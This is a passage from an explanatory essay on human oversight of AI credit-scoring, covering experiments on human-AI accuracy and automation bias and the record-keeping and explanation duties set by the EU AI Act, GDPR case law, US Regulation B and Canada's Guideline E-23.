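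Parole is closer to lending than radiology is, because both require predicting what a person will do. In the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, participants were right about 60% of the time whether they had no AI, AI recommendations, or recommendations plus charts of the AI's supposed bias. Their decisions to deny parole were right more often with the charts. Since overall accuracy did not rise, they probably also released more people they should have kept in prison. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse. Professional parole boards might have responded differently from these untrained participants.

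### What changes as models improve

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, AI alone outperformed people alone in two-thirds of the results, and adding a person lowered accuracy in that group. Models now outperform people on many more tasks, so that group should include a larger share of decisions today.

Newer results fit that expectation. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, and their figures run to October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61), based on 1,955 results. They did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18), but this is based on only 171 results because few of the experiments had tested the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, the second average is −0.20, so it would be rash to conclude that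 synergy has become rarer since 2023.

In this newer set, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. They also caution that AI agents can miss studies or misread their designs, although a second agent from another developer found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers.

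Arithmetic suggests why synergy becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right in a share a of cases and the officer rejects a share r of its right answers, she has to catch more than

r · a / (1 − a)

of its errors for the pair to do better than the AI alone. Suppose she rejects 5% of right answers. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she needs to catch more than 20% of its errors. At 95% accuracy, she needs to catch more than 95% of them. At 99%, she could catch every error and still do harm, because she would overturn about five right answers for each wrong one.

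The officer could avoid this problem by intervening only when she has information that the model lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, that information was the clinical history, which the AI, an image classifier, could not read. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, however, GPT-4 received both the scans and a written description of the patient. Officers will similarly have less information that the model lacks as lenders give their models more documents, though they may still learn things in conversation that nobody wrote down.

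Published trials also lag behind the technology. GPT-4 was already an old model when the trial appeared in April 2026. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that the two together did not always beat the model alone. The size of these effects will probably change with newer models. Whether the person or the AI performs better alone seems more likely to keep mattering, because it mattered in both the older and the newer sets of experiments.

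### Dividing the work

Usually the AI recommends and a person decides, but the two can also divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and co-authors in which an AI classified the images it was predicted to classify more accurately than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Dividing the work does not always help. In another experiment, AI-drafted summaries that people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote themselves scored 5.8. The 2024 analysis contained only four results from experiments that divided the work. In the 2026 set, experiments with some division of labour again had better results for synergy.

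A person and an AI can also judge the same case separately, and a fixed rule can then combine their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with explained AI advice in 16 conditions and found it more accurate in 11. For expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain AI advice, but combining independent judgements raised accuracy by three percentage points. The method did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than guessing and so had almost nothing to add. Independent judgements also avoid the double counting that hurt the radiologists, if the rule accounts for the evidence that the person and the AI share.

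### Choosing the baseline

Synergy is a sensible standard when an organisation is free to choose between a person, an AI and both. If a loan officer working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the lender is paying for an officer whose involvement lowers accuracy. But where the law requires a person to decide, the AI alone is not an option. Vaccaro and colleagues accept human augmentation as a suitable measure when full automation would be unethical, unsafe or illegal. For a lender legally barred from full automation, the augmentation result (g = 0.64) is a better guide to whether AI advice is worth having than the synergy result (g = −0.23).

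However, augmentation has a serious weakness as a measure of oversight. A loan officer who always agrees with a more accurate model shows a large gain over working alone, but she provides no oversight. If the law requires a human decision because someone should be able to stop the model's bad decisions, the lender also needs to know how many of them she stops.

Some researchers try to measure this directly as "appropriate reliance", the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured it and finds that researchers do not agree on the metrics. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative one in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results give little indication of how experienced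 loan officers would do.

Any of these measures can mislead if it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the AI alone makes 20 errors in 100 cases, and two of them are serious, such as refusing an applicant because of someone else's debts. If a serious error does as much harm as ten ordinary ones, the total harm is 18 + 20 = 38. An officer who catches four errors, including both serious ones, but overturns eight right answers leaves 24 ordinary errors, for a total harm of 24. The pair is less accurate than the AI alone but does much less harm to the lender and its applicants. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where including a person may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes.

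The lender can test which situation it is in. MIT Sloan reports that Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The lender could run one using old loans whose outcomes it knows. It should also add some files with planted serious errors, because a few hundred ordinary files may contain too few such errors to show whether officers catch them.

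## What the law requires to be recorded and explained

The law partly determines which records the lender keeps and which explanations it gives. In the European Union, the AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets rules for logs, information for operators, human oversight and explanations. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and new Canadian rules for banks and insurers take effect in 2027. Each rule requires a particular kind of record or explanation, which a lender can often supply without achieving the rule's purpose.

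### Who has which duty, and from when

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If the lender rents its scoring system, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds its own system is both.

| Duty in the AI Act | Who has it | Start date for credit systems |
|---|---|---|
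| Automatic event logs (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it, deployer assigns people | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation to the person affected (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

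All of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force and delayed the first four. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which Mondaq says include credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Legislators delayed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

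The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change its start date. The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given to consumers in the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium). The right's practical effect before December 2027 is unclear, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet.

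Older systems may be exempt from all five duties. If a high-risk system is on the market before the duties take effect for it, the Act applies only if its design later changes significantly. One sale before that date is enough for the exemption, which also covers identical copies sold later. A lender could therefore install a scoring system in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and have no duties to its applicants under these articles. The software company would have to avoid significant design changes, though, which is hard to imagine for a system built on a language model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

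Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU has only gained time. This is true of the five duties in the table, whose wording the amendment did not change. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but for records and explanations, the more serious problem is that several requirements are easy to meet without helping anyone.

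### Logs without reasons

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives three purposes for the logs. They should help identify situations in which the system becomes risky or changes substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For credit, which has no such list, the software company could log the time, model version, score and any error for every application. That log would probably satisfy Article 12, and it would let the company notice if scores drifted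 or refusals suddenly doubled. But it would omit the outdated tax return and the new 12% threshold, the two leads the auditor got from a full trace. Article 12 also does not require protection against later editing, such as hashes held by an outsider.

A technical standard could fill these gaps. Companies that follow a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) are presumed to comply with the Act. Standards bodies have been drafting a standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. In July 2026 the legislators were still citing late standards as a reason for delay, and wrote only that the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time". A good standard could require lenders to log input files and thresholds, but it could not make a log show why the model arrived at 14%.

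Both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Six months is too short for lending, where an applicant may complain after a year and a borrower may default after three years. A regulator could argue that "appropriate" means several years for a loan, but until one does, the lender decides. The amendment lets the EU's AI Office order companies to retain data, but only for systems the office supervises, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model.

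The duty also covers only logs the company controls. The developer of the underlying language model may hold the version history without being the provider or the deployer of the credit system. The Act requires the provider and such suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the amendment adds fines for breaking this rule. This requirement helps the software company, but the lender still depends on its own contracts.

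### What the loan officer must be told

Article 13 of the original AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to read its logs. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output.

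The figures for particular groups might warn the officer that the model misreads the papers of self-employed applicants, but averages do not show her whether the refusal in front of her is a mistake. Article 13 does not require a confidence score for each output, or evidence that any score shown is calibrated. A chart of SHAP values would probably count as a feature that helps explain the output, despite the limits of such attributions.

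Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them and override or stop them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, this includes enabling those people "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. A warning on the screen might satisfy this, but in the photo experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, a warning and feedback barely improved people's answers. The real aim is for somebody to catch bad outputs, and awareness is a poor substitute for that. Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether people catch them, for example by planting errors.

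The lender must also assign competent people to oversee the system, according to the European Commission's summary in *Article 26*. The amendment weakened a related duty on training, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any specific level of it. A lender that shows its officers one slide about automation bias each year, then gives them forty seconds per file, could claim to have complied. A regulator might reasonably reply that forty seconds is too short for oversight, and could use the log as evidence.

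### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An applicant in the EU already has a stronger right under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the decision to refuse her.

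An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which people got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice required a much fuller explanation than CK had received, though not as much as the expert wanted. She is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow it. A system's complexity does not remove the duty to explain it. The agency also had to explain the difference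 between the good score it had disclosed and the bad one behind the refusal.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that an explanation be faithful, not merely plausible. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the refused loan applicant that an income of $60,000 would have been enough.

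CK has little power to check the explanation she is given. The Vienna court asked whether the information must be detailed enough for the recipient to verify it. The Court of Justice answered that people can check their own personal data under the general right of access, but it did not give them a right to the formula or to other people's scores. CK found out that the agency's explanation was wrong because it didn't match the outcome. If the agency had said her address was the reason, she would have had no grounds to doubt it.

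The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court. That authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake is incompatible with the GDPR.

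This procedure can provide the check that CK lacked. An authority that holds the formula and her data can recompute the score and compare it with the explanation. If the model is opaque, the authority would have to rerun it, so the company must still have the version that produced the score. An Austrian court first ruled for CK in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice's judgment, and by the time of that judgment a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had nothing to rerun.

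### When a person makes the final decision

This GDPR right is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may still cover the lender's refusals even though an officer confirms each one. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender whose officer upholds nearly every recommendation within forty seconds may meet that condition.

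Article 86 of the AI Act covers cases in which the officer really decides. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have relied on the output of a high-risk system and affected the person significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may limit its practical effect. It could still matter a good deal in lending, since many lenders keep a person in charge of refusals.

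A decision trace can accurately show the AI's role, since it records the score, the threshold and the officer's decision. "Main elements" is vaguer. If it means the score and the threshold, the trace is again enough, but the applicant learns little that she could dispute. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the explanation must allow people to challenge the decision effectively, which suggests it should cover the factors behind the score. The lender would then have to pass on an attribution from the software company or the language model's own justification, and either may be unfaithful. Article 86 contains no explicit test of accuracy. Courts may well adopt the "actually applied" standard from the GDPR, but the Act's wording does not require them to.

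### Specific reasons in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state the specific reasons or explain how to get them. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender cannot just state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

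The duty remains in force. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees it, said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but only Congress can repeal the duty.

The commentary's advice on choosing reasons suits scorecards, which give an applicant points for each factor. One accepted method is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another is to compare her with all applicants. Because the baselines differ, two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully give the same applicant different sets of reasons, both true.

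An opaque model has no points to compare, so the lender has to use something like an attribution instead. The resulting letter can take the form the law requires and still be false. For example, if the attribution software fills in missing incomes from applicants with similar debts, the letter may cite "excessive obligations in relation to income" even though the model ignores debt. That reason is specific and familiar, but it breaches the accuracy requirement, and neither the applicant nor a regulator could tell from the letter. The lender can catch the mistake by rerunning the model with only the debt figure changed.

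Even an accurate reason may not give an applicant enough detail to act on. US lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can cite "insufficient income" without disclosing the $48,000 they used or the $60,000 they would have accepted. The applicant would probably never discover that the figure came from an outdated tax return. An EU applicant could ask for her data and see the wrong figure. The US rule on retention is better, however. Lenders must keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying her, and longer once they know of an official investigation. Even this can be too short, because applicants have five years to sue.

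### Canada's rules for banks and insurers

Canada's new rules govern how financial institutions manage their models but do not give applicants a right to reasons for decisions. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models, including those from outside suppliers. Institutions are to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, have people who did not develop a model review it, and monitor it in use, with stricter controls for riskier models.

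The guideline counts a model's input data as part of the model, so a reviewer should examine the program that took an old income figure from a tax return when newer payslips were in the file. This rule probably has the best chance of all these rules of exposing that fault before it affects hundreds of applicants, because someone has to look for faults without waiting for a complaint.

The guideline is weak on individual decisions. A reviewer can approve a model that predicts defaults well on average but refuses some people for bad reasons, and the guideline leaves each institution to judge how explainable a given model needs to be. An institution that rents its model remains responsible for the risk, but the guideline does not bind the software company. If the company will not let the reviewer query the model, the institution must accept a weaker review or find another supplier.
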